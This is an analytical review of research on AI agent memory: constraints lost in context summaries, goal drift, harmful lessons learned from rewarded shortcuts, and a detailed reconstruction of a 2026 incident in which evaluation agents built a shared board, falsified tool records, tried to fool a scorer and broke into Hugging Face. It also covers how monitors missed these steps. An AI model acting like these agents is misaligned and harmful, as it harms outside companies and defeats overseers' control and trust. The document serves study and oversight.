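Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what is lost when a summary replaces a full context window, a step called compaction. In one of their benchmarks, agents must rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, going online, or wrapping the original in new code. Although the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth summary and 2.65 by the thirtieth, because each summary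 builds on the one before and nothing restores a lost rule.

GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The timing of compaction made no measurable difference to the task scores of GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the omissions.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 user-set constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary omitted 19% of them. The omission rate was 6.2% for requirements about what to build, 35.9% for instructions about how to work, and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover the purpose of a program by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "Don't touch the billing folder" may exist only in the conversation.

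The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so it did not start because the agents had lost the rules. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the loss, since an agent in the middle of breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the effect of losing a rule. It gave agents legitimate tasks with an unsafe action available, using four kinds of task that readily produce violations. No agent broke the rules when it had the full context or a shortened context that kept the rules. When the shortened context omitted them, agents broke them in 87% of cases. Losing the rules is therefore enough to cause violations in tasks like these, although agents can also break rules that are still in their context.

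*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from a slower effect, in which a prohibition stays in the context window but loses its influence as the conversation grows. An overseer can check for deletion by searching the summary for the rule, but has to watch what the agent does to check for lost influence.

### Copying past conduct

An agent's record of its own actions also gives it examples to imitate. Researchers have studied this mostly as goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over a long run.

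Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news stories pushed the agent towards the opposing goal, profit. The drift score compares how the agent spent its budget with and without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

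Over 30 steps with a plainly worded goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. In a harder version, the agent temporarily pursued the opposite goal for up to 64 steps, then had to return to its original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the opposite goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell those it already held.

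Arike and colleagues tested whether length alone caused the drift by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly fell well below its earlier level. They then restored the other messages and replaced only the agent's own replies with random sentences. The agent drifted more when its history contained more of these sentences. The researchers call this result suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that the agent was continuing a pattern in its own record.

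In a follow-up study, *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the investment simulation on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure.

The researchers then gave the same models a history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. After a longer history that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did. An operator who replaces an agent's model halfway through a job but keeps the old notes creates a similar situation.

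Some models' histories also kept them from adopting a new goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually succeeded.

Menon and colleagues gave the models contradictory goals in the instructions and in a user's message, with no history at all. Qwen3-235B was among the best at obeying its instructions in this test, yet it was one of the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user but switched goals reliably when their instructions changed. A short test in a clean context evidently doesn't predict how a model will treat a long record, which may be the most useful result for testers.

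Drift also isn't always bad conduct. In Menon and colleagues' second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, models were assigned the goal of seeing insured patients first and pressured to see the sickest first. Most kept to the assigned goal, and a model that gave way would have scored worse for making a kinder decision. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents drift more readily in some directions than others, and lists the model's own values, outside pressure and accumulated context among the causes.

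The same copying occurs when the examples come from a searchable store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents closely follow stored records of their earlier work on similar tasks, so an error in one record spreads to later tasks. Errors can survive after someone deletes the faulty entry. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) that an agent acts on a wrong rule it has saved, then derives the same rule again from the record of that action.

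### Lessons from what paid off

Rewarded experience can also change an agent in ways its developers did not intend, which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B do ordinary software repairs for three rounds and distil its experience into strategies. Adding those strategies to the agent's context lowered its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of those requests that succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout.

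Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too heavily on past experience without considering whether it applied. This is plausible, because a record of completed jobs contains no examples of refusing one. The comparison doesn't show whether the lessons themselves caused the harm, because Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that irrelevant text in the same position can also affect an agent.

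The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent had earned good feedback for reassuring people, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the agents took the harmful shortcut 71.8% of the time on average, but never did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut attractive, the figure measures how susceptible the models are to such histories, not how often this would happen in real use.

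In a more natural version, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 simulated rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. A tester who had stopped at round 50 would have passed the agent. This is a single simulated history with ten test questions at each check, but it illustrates how much one incident can matter.

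*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied a milder case. Its agents could answer maths problems directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Because the tool's penalty is 0.5 larger, using it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem (0.5/1.2) or 10 on a hard one (0.5/5.0). Agents that skip the tool on easy problems are right to do so. The experiment tested whether five rounds of easy problems would make them skip it on hard ones.

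| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs of good and bad answers to use the tool | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward to use the tool | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two copies with extra training started out ahead of the original Qwen3-4B and finished slightly behind it. Han and colleagues call the change a tipping process, though in their figures tool use mostly declined gradually over the rounds. The term better fits the refund agent's sudden change at round 60. Using a calculator-like tool is very different from following a safety rule, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that experience can undo a trained habit than that it makes agents dangerous.

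Experience can also improve conduct. Han and colleagues had eight agents choose repeatedly whether to collude, which paid off only if enough of them joined in. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a separate bargaining game, trained agents kept to their assigned roles through all six rounds, while untrained ones increasingly abandoned them. The agents' learning depended on what the environment rewarded, which a developer may have no control over after release.

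### Facts that have expired

An agent can also go wrong by trusting a note that used to be true. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' cases, an email thread asked the agent to confirm an address and included a corrected postcode, but the agent replied with the old postcode from its memory. Ding and colleagues describe how a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence merely because a search ranks it higher. In Zhou and colleagues' reversal tests, an agent that kept every old entry in use did worse than one with no memory.

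Accurate notes also cause trouble when the agent applies them to the wrong person. In another case from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a summary merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. The agent then promised a third employee £20,000 without authorisation.

### Remedies and their price

Several of these studies measured what happens when someone intervenes.

| Remedy | Measured by | Without it | With it |
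|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that its memories are references and not rules | Shao and colleagues | 20.6% of harmful coding requests succeed | 13.1% |
| The same instruction, in the cases with tempting shortcuts | Shao and colleagues | 71.8% unsafe | 51.4% |
| Keep the constraints when shortening the context | *The Missing Boundary* | 87% cross the boundary | 0% |
| Search only recent exchanges | Al-Tawaha and colleagues | violation rate of about 0.3 to 0.5 with wide search | about 0.1 to 0.2 |

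Wiping the memory is the most thorough remedy, and it removed the unsafe behaviour entirely in Shao and colleagues' shortcut cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful changes in memory, also found much less unsafe behaviour without the memory. But wiping also discards everything useful, and it lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by about two thirds in Huang and colleagues' tests. Searching only recent exchanges is a compromise, but the agent then can't find anything older.

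Reminders are easy to add but only partly effective. Arike and colleagues nearly eliminated drift under pressure by adding a few sentences telling the agent that it had one goal and should ignore the other. This was not enough when the agent had to change course after a long temporary phase, which required it to depart from its own past behavior. The instruction that Shao and colleagues tested also helped, but the agent remained far less safe than it had been before it accumulated any memory. Fixed warnings in the prompt were also insufficient in MemEvoBench.

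Keeping the constraints through each summary looks like the best option, since a list of rules takes up very little space. Because the models left rules out even when asked to keep them, the harness should copy the list instead. That is easy for rules set in advance and harder for those a user mentions in passing. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tried detecting constraints automatically and restoring them after compression. Without this step, the share of constraints that survived fell from 55% to 18% and then 2% as compression became more severe. With it, the shares were 83%, 65% and 60%, so an overseer relying on this method would still lose two in five constraints under the most severe compression.

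Salle and colleagues tested keeping everything by saving the full transcript to a file that the agent could reread. This brought no gain over ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a research-replication benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a checker that examines what the agent has retrieved before it writes a reply, looking for signs of a violation such as a mismatch between the person in the request and the person in the stored note. If the checker predicts a violation, the harness can remove the suspect item, answer without memory or send the request for verification. The checker caught 97.0% of violations in the medical office and 98.4% at the registrar. Its F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573 imply that somewhat under half of its alarms were false in the medical office and about 60% at the registrar. False alarms would make up a larger share on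 ordinary requests, where violations are rarer, and each one deprives the agent of a useful memory or takes up a person's time.

Reviewing what stays in an agent's memory can be worth the effort. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* proposes deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves or that have led to poor results. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou keep only the raw record of what the agent did and how it turned out, and have the model work out fresh guidance for each task. This gave higher success on new tasks than the other memory designs they tried, at the lowest average cost in model calls. However, they measured task success, and a reward-seeking shortcut can look like success in a raw record too.

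### From simulated weeks to real months

These experiments are short. The longest simulated histories have about 4,000 interactions, and the investment simulations run for well under 100 steps. If an agent learns a bad lesson from an incident that happens once in 10,000 requests, a 100-round experiment has about a 1% chance of including that incident, and a 4,000-interaction history has about a 33% chance. A busy hotel chain could handle 10,000 requests in a week.

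The simulations also apply cruder pressure than real life does, since real agents are unlikely, as Arike and colleagues point out, to face a choice between two opposite goals or such persistent attempts to talk them out of one. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, and the newer models' clean results in Menon and colleagues' rerun support that advice. Those results may also mean that some of the rates above already overstate the problem for the latest models, which these experiments did not include.

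In real use, customers complain, staff notice odd refunds and someone eventually corrects the agent's notes. Most of the experiments leave out these safeguards, which probably makes the agents look worse than they would in practice. The simulations also can't reproduce how staff stop checking an agent that has been reliable for months, which would make a late change in its conduct harder to catch.

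## Records of deployed agents

Simulations leave out most of what surrounds a working agent, and investigations of real incidents supply some of it. The best-documented incident is from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation rather than for customers, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. But the agents worked for days on real computers, built up a store of notes that no developer had given them, and attacked a real company.

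Two accounts came out on 26 August: a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out METR's investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

### A memory that nobody designed

In the ExploitGym evaluation, each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to break into it and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

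Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some found that a shared internal service would store short pieces of text. On the evening of 8 July, one of them used it as a message board to post a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

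The board was external memory, since agents wrote to it, read from it and acted on what they read. The habit of writing to it may have started with private notes. OpenAI found that agents in training had left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory for themselves, and that other agents came across the notes and inferred that other agents were present. Notes that an agent left for its own use became shared without any change to the software.

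METR's account suggests that the board did for hundreds of agents what memory does for one. The agent that started the board was running low on budget when, about ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and far more budget. The first agent posted a compressed file of its notes. The second read them, reasoned that the first had already inspected a piece of code, and skipped that step. The second agent later sent roughly one in ten of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

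The agents' computers sometimes reset, which returned an agent's own memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents seem to have backed up their notes there for this reason. One agent found messages under its own name and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

As the store grew, listing its top level produced 14 megabytes of text, and two agents independently invented personal mailboxes to get around this. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures and signed 429 messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

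A false belief shaped the agents' work more than any of these inventions did. They thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way, an idea they took from the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. OpenAI had not built such a check, and as METR understands it, agents could have got a perfect score by submitting flags that agents on the board had worked out on its first night. The first agent passed the belief on in its handover, and the second organised hundreds of others to fool the nonexistent check. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so agents that might have learned the truth could no longer tell the others.

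### How much planning there was

Some of the agents' written reasoning meets Bush and colleagues' three requirements for planning about as clearly as text can. One agent had prepared a script to interfere with the scoring of its task. It estimated a more than 90% chance that the flag it already had would be accepted, and estimated that the script would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%. It deleted the script minutes before submitting.

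The attack as a whole was less deliberate than its scale suggests. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and joined because they hoped to find something useful to share. Much of the planning was on the board, in assignments, deadlines and rules about who could veto what. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. An overseer who examined only that teammate, and not the board, could not have predicted what it would do.

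### What investigators could reconstruct

METR had a copy of the board, with about 1.2 million entries (mostly fragments of files), and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of six more.

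The messages were text, but people couldn't easily read them because agents wrote in a compressed shorthand. Other agents often understood messages that seemed to lack the necessary context. METR suggests that instances of the same model, working on similar tasks, already shared much of that context. To work out what a message was for, the investigators had to connect it to the reasoning of the agents that wrote and read it. They identified 5,855 files, decoded 4,489 of them, and inspected far fewer. Someone with access only to the board would have known that agents were cooperating but would have struggled to say on what.

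METR could learn much more from the agents' reasoning. An automated classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents (an agent could have several motives). Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

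OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' main motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Its classifier labeled this the primary motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or transcripts the primary motive for roughly 30%. METR concedes that the two motives were often hard to separate. If investigators with full access to the agents' reasoning can't settle this, a monitor with a few seconds per decision probably can't either.

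### Where the reconstruction fails

METR's first sets of data show that findings can depend heavily on who selects the evidence. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tried to trace 15 messages about Hugging Face to their authors and found only three in that set. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. METR discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records only after it received about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the board.

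At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose record differs from what the agent ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones, because a good forgery would not be visible in the transcript. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs. But the transcripts OpenAI gave METR did contain faked output, so it would be unwise to treat an agent's action log as independent evidence if the agent can access the system that produces it.

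METR also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. METR therefore couldn't test influence directly by editing one entry and running the agent again. Instead, it had an AI model rate how much each agent changed course after reading a message. Participation also rose quickly after an agent confirmed on the board that a method of attack worked, from about 20% of the agents there to over 90%. This is good evidence that the shared memory influenced the agents, though it can't show what any particular agent would have done without it.

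The volume of text was another limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the second model involved in the attack. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, the analysis described a malicious contribution to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the agents lied deliberately, but isn't confident that it would have noticed if they had.

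OpenAI set the dates of METR's review, agreed on seven questions with METR, and could redact anything not already public. METR believes no redaction hid anything important to its conclusions. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that an investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

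### Ten weeks from the first note

At least one board came before the July board. OpenAI's chronology, together with one date from Hugging Face via METR, shows how long the activity went on before anyone understood it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posted a request for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed the board and the internet access |
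| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run probed the internal network | Responders traced an alert to the run and its board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic brought down the shared service | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents set up a new board | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
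| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in a day later |

Sixty-nine days passed between the first request and that connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others, and the chronology supports this. Staff had seen the board in May and again in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know in early July that the board existed or understand what it meant. OpenAI had access to the agents' memory, but nobody had both the job of deciding what notes between supposedly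 isolated agents implied and the authority to stop the run on that basis.

The rebuild on 6 July was an unplanned experiment in wiping an agent's memory. It erased every message, but agents had a new board running in under three days. OpenAI points out that the model behind these agents was trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. Erasing the messages did not remove whatever the model's weights had retained from training about communicating this way.

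On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain the administrator access those agents had once had. This second model was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, with different later training, so the old memory was enough to restore access even though the weights had changed. Anyone cleaning up after such an incident has to deal with both the model and everything it may have written down, including in places people may not think of as memory.

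### Watching sequences instead of single actions

OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought of some agents, mainly those its staff used for coding, and has extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. It aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The monitors look at the model's available reasoning, its tool actions and sequences of activity. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. In the most severe cases, the system pages someone at any hour, and the teams must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

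The incident is a fairly good example of why monitors should judge sequences of actions. Looking up a file, saving a short piece of text and reading a list are all ordinary actions, and a monitor that judges them one by one would be unlikely to flag them. OpenAI's security analysis similarly notes that agents can combine weaknesses and permissions into attacks that assessing each weakness separately would miss.

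Monitoring one agent's sequence of actions isn't enough when agents share memory. On 10 July one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board. Other agents took credentials from the board and used them to read private data, and some of them had done nothing else to obtain those credentials. The whole sequence was visible only by reading the board together with several transcripts. OpenAI's new escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs, which should help if the monitors can see the places where agents leave things for each other.

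OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, and its own staff tested it. One of METR's early automated searches for deception missed the falsified tool calls entirely, which also suggests caution. A monitor that reads reasoning will do worse on models that write less of it, as happened with Astra in the standard monitorability tests.

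OpenAI found that the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the board. Short tests of the same model would have made the problem look rarer than it was.

### What an incident says about ordinary use

A customer's agent runs under different conditions, and OpenAI has some evidence that this matters. In a new test, models on ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its public products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has repeated them. The results fit research on task performance, where changing only the harness changed the results considerably.

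The incident can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched, but 1,200 out of tens of thousands is well under a tenth. The figure of over 90% joining the attack covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. The 700 attackers are also not independent evidence of how a model behaves. Most joined after reading what others had posted, so they are closer to one case than 700 for estimating how often such attacks start.

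An operator who wants a rate has to look at sessions in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of sessions and a reviewer notices it with probability $d$. If $n$ independent sessions all look clean, the largest $p$ that remains reasonably compatible with this (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

$$(1 - pd)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

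If a reviewer who notices half of all failures finds none in 30,000 sessions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000. An operator running 10,000 sessions a week could then have up to two failures in an average week. The calculation holds only if sessions are independent, and they aren't if agents read each other's notes. One bad note can cause failures in thousands of sessions at once, even after a long clean record.

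Published incidents are a poor substitute for such a review because they include only what somebody noticed and a company chose to disclose. The first board became known largely because users of its successor attacked an outside company. METR mentions reports of similar improvised boards among other companies' agents, so OpenAI is probably not unusual in having had one.

### Containment or memory

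The incident can naturally be read as a containment failure in which memory was incidental. If the agents had stayed isolated, there would have been no board and no attack, however badly they behaved. Most of the security changes OpenAI describes concern networks, permissions and separation. The company also calls the circumstances an outlier that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents.

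This is mostly right about how Hugging Face was harmed. It is less convincing about the board, because keeping the agents apart was itself a rule about memory, meant to guarantee that nothing one agent stored could reach another. In May, agents got around that rule using access OpenAI had given them to install software, without exploiting any vulnerability. A list of every place where one agent could write something another might read would have revealed this, but a review of security flaws alone would not have.

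If one agent escaped containment, the board could also let hundreds of others use its discoveries within hours, whereas an escaped agent without a shared memory can use only what it finds itself. METR judged that the agents reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks. METR admits that the difficulty of those milestones is hard to judge, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were after.

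OpenAI's review of the model's training is further evidence against a purely technical explanation. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks training reinforced this behaviour, partly as a side effect of rewarding proper collaboration. If so, stronger barriers between agents would have contained the behaviour but not removed the tendency.

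Isolation is also less useful for agents in ordinary work. OpenAI could respond by cutting its test agents off from nearly everything, but the hotel's booking agent needs its notes, a connection to the outside world and access to customers' payments to do its job. Its operator therefore has to rely much more on knowing what the agent has stored and what it is likely to do with it.

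## Surveys, rules and practice on overseeing agent memory

An operator who can't isolate the hotel's booking agent needs to know what it has stored, where each entry came from and which decisions each entry has affected. In practice, this means recording what the agent writes to and reads from memory, keeping old versions, testing the agent with its real notes, reviewing entries and deleting some of them.

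### Recording and restoring

A useful memory log records both reads and writes. For each write, it records the text, the time and the source, such as a guest's email or the agent's own guess. For each read, it records the entries returned and the action that followed. An operator who finds a false note can then list the refund decisions the agent made after retrieving it. If the log recorded only writes, the operator would have to recheck every refund decision made since the note appeared.

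Ding and colleagues propose a fuller record for each entry. For one of the hotel's notes, it might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Content | Refunds above £200 need a manager's approval |
| Authority to affect actions | The general manager |
| Scope | Refunds at this hotel |
| How it can change | Only a manager can replace it |
| Source | Email to staff |
| Actions it has affected | Refunds 118 and 131 |
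| Kind of entry | Policy, as opposed to evidence, a preference, a skill or a commitment to act |
| Time | 3 March, 09:14 |

Most memory systems, they observe, explicitly store only the content.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues needed source records to attribute violations to memory, and METR used transcripts to trace messages to the agents that posted them. Because some of those transcripts contained faked tool output, the harness should write source records somewhere the agent can't reach. Even accurate records can't show whether a note influenced the agent. Testing that requires editing the note and rerunning the agent.

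The cost depends on how much the log contains. Suppose a hotel chain's agent handles 10,000 requests a week, with 20 model calls per request and 100,000 tokens of context per call. A full record would be 20 billion tokens a week, or roughly 80 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Having a model read it all would cost $20,000 a week at a dollar per million tokens. A log of memory events alone, with 11 short entries per request, would be about 20 megabytes a week.

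Saved versions of the memory let an operator go back to the state before a bad entry, or give investigators the notes the agent had on a particular day. This is easy with text files, but restoring them doesn't undo anything the agent did outside its memory. If the agent has paid a refund since the saved version, the restored agent has no record of it and may pay again. Ding and colleagues describe a subtler case, taken from a paper on a system called ACR-Fence, in which the restored agent words its request slightly differently, so the payment system treats it as new. The remedy is to log each outside action and give the restored agent the logged result instead of letting it send the request again.

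Restoring a saved version also discards every good note written since. None of the works that Ding and colleagues surveyed reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes, so the case for keeping saved versions rests mainly on long experience with databases.

### Testing, reviewing and deleting

An operator can use Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method to catch changes like the refund agent's sudden one at round 60, running the same 40 requests on a fresh copy of the memory each week. If a change in conduct affects 5% of requests, 40 tests have an 87% chance of revealing it at least once, but only a 33% chance if it affects 1%. Running each request with an empty memory as well, for comparison, brings the total to 80 runs a week. For a chain handling 10,000 requests, this adds under 1% to the cost of running the agent. Testers also have to stop the test runs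 from saving notes or paying real refunds.

Reviewing memory entries before they are saved could stop false notes, planted instructions and bad lessons from doing harm. If people do the reviewing, it takes much more time than testing. An agent that writes one note per request would produce 10,000 notes a week, and reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours. If people reviewed only the 5% that set rules or permissions, it would take about four hours.

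*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) offers some evidence from a related system, an agent for credit decisions that repairs its own harness while its model stays fixed. The agent made at most four changes in a run when a gate decided which repairs to admit, and up to 13 without the gate. The gate slowed the build-up of special rules, but the count doesn't show that it admitted the right repairs, and these were changes to the harness, not notes. Reviewing notes one at a time also misses dangers that depend on the surrounding text, like those in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests.

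Wiping the whole memory works even when nobody knows which entry caused the problem, but Huang and colleagues measured a loss in performance. Deleting a single entry is harder because the agent may already have copied it into a summary, a search index or a saved procedure. Some systems "forget" by ranking old entries lower in searches, but Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still retrieve them.

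### What 435 papers cover

Ding and colleagues' survey is the best available guide to how much research exists on each of these steps. They started with 97 works, mainly recent surveys and papers closely related to their own, then followed citations two steps in each direction and ran 15 rounds of searches, mostly for work from 2023 to 2026. The first two rounds added 147 mainstream papers on agent memory and its benchmarks. The next eight looked for work on governing memory, including permissions, deletion and recovery, and added 171. The last five rounds added only 20.

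They labelled each work with the stages of a memory's life that it deals with, so one paper can count several times.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 269 | 62% |
| Write | 200 | 46% |
| Act on what was retrieved | 141 | 32% |
| Organise | 128 | 29% |
| Update | 127 | 29% |
| Audit | 88 | 20% |
| Validate before use | 87 | 20% |
| Observe (choose what to keep) | 68 | 16% |
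| Forget | 66 | 15% |
| Roll back | 27 | 6% |

A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the original labels, and their stage labels matched the originals 82% of the time. Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished job and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the last, which matters most, is rarer still.

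Part of the gap exists because almost any paper on memory has to deal with retrieval, while few have to deal with undoing a payment. The counts also measure researchers' interest, not what products can do. A company might have excellent recovery tools and never publish a paper about them. But the searches favoured governance and still found little on rollback, which makes the imbalance more convincing. The imbalance seems to be shrinking, as the share of works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rolling back rose from 12% for 2023 to 46% for 2026.

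### Monitoring at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that regulators assume a monitoring infrastructure most companies don't have. They report that the share of agents' tools that take action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

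Their example is a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that logs of every step cost too much to keep and process, and that the data is spread across several companies that don't share it. The hotel has the same problem if one supplier runs the model and another holds the notes. Automated checks also add cost. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations once added 23% to the cost of running a model and now add about 1%, because a light check covers everything and the expensive one covers only what the light check flags. People then have to judge the alarms, and the precedent from computer security is discouraging, since 71% of staff in security operations centres reported burnout.

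They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and logging selectively, as network engineers do when they record one packet in a thousand. Monitoring by risk makes sense for memory too, but sampling does not, because a single false note can affect decisions for months and a log of one write in a thousand would almost certainly miss it. Memory writes are few enough to log in full, and logging the rest of the transcript selectively would still save money.

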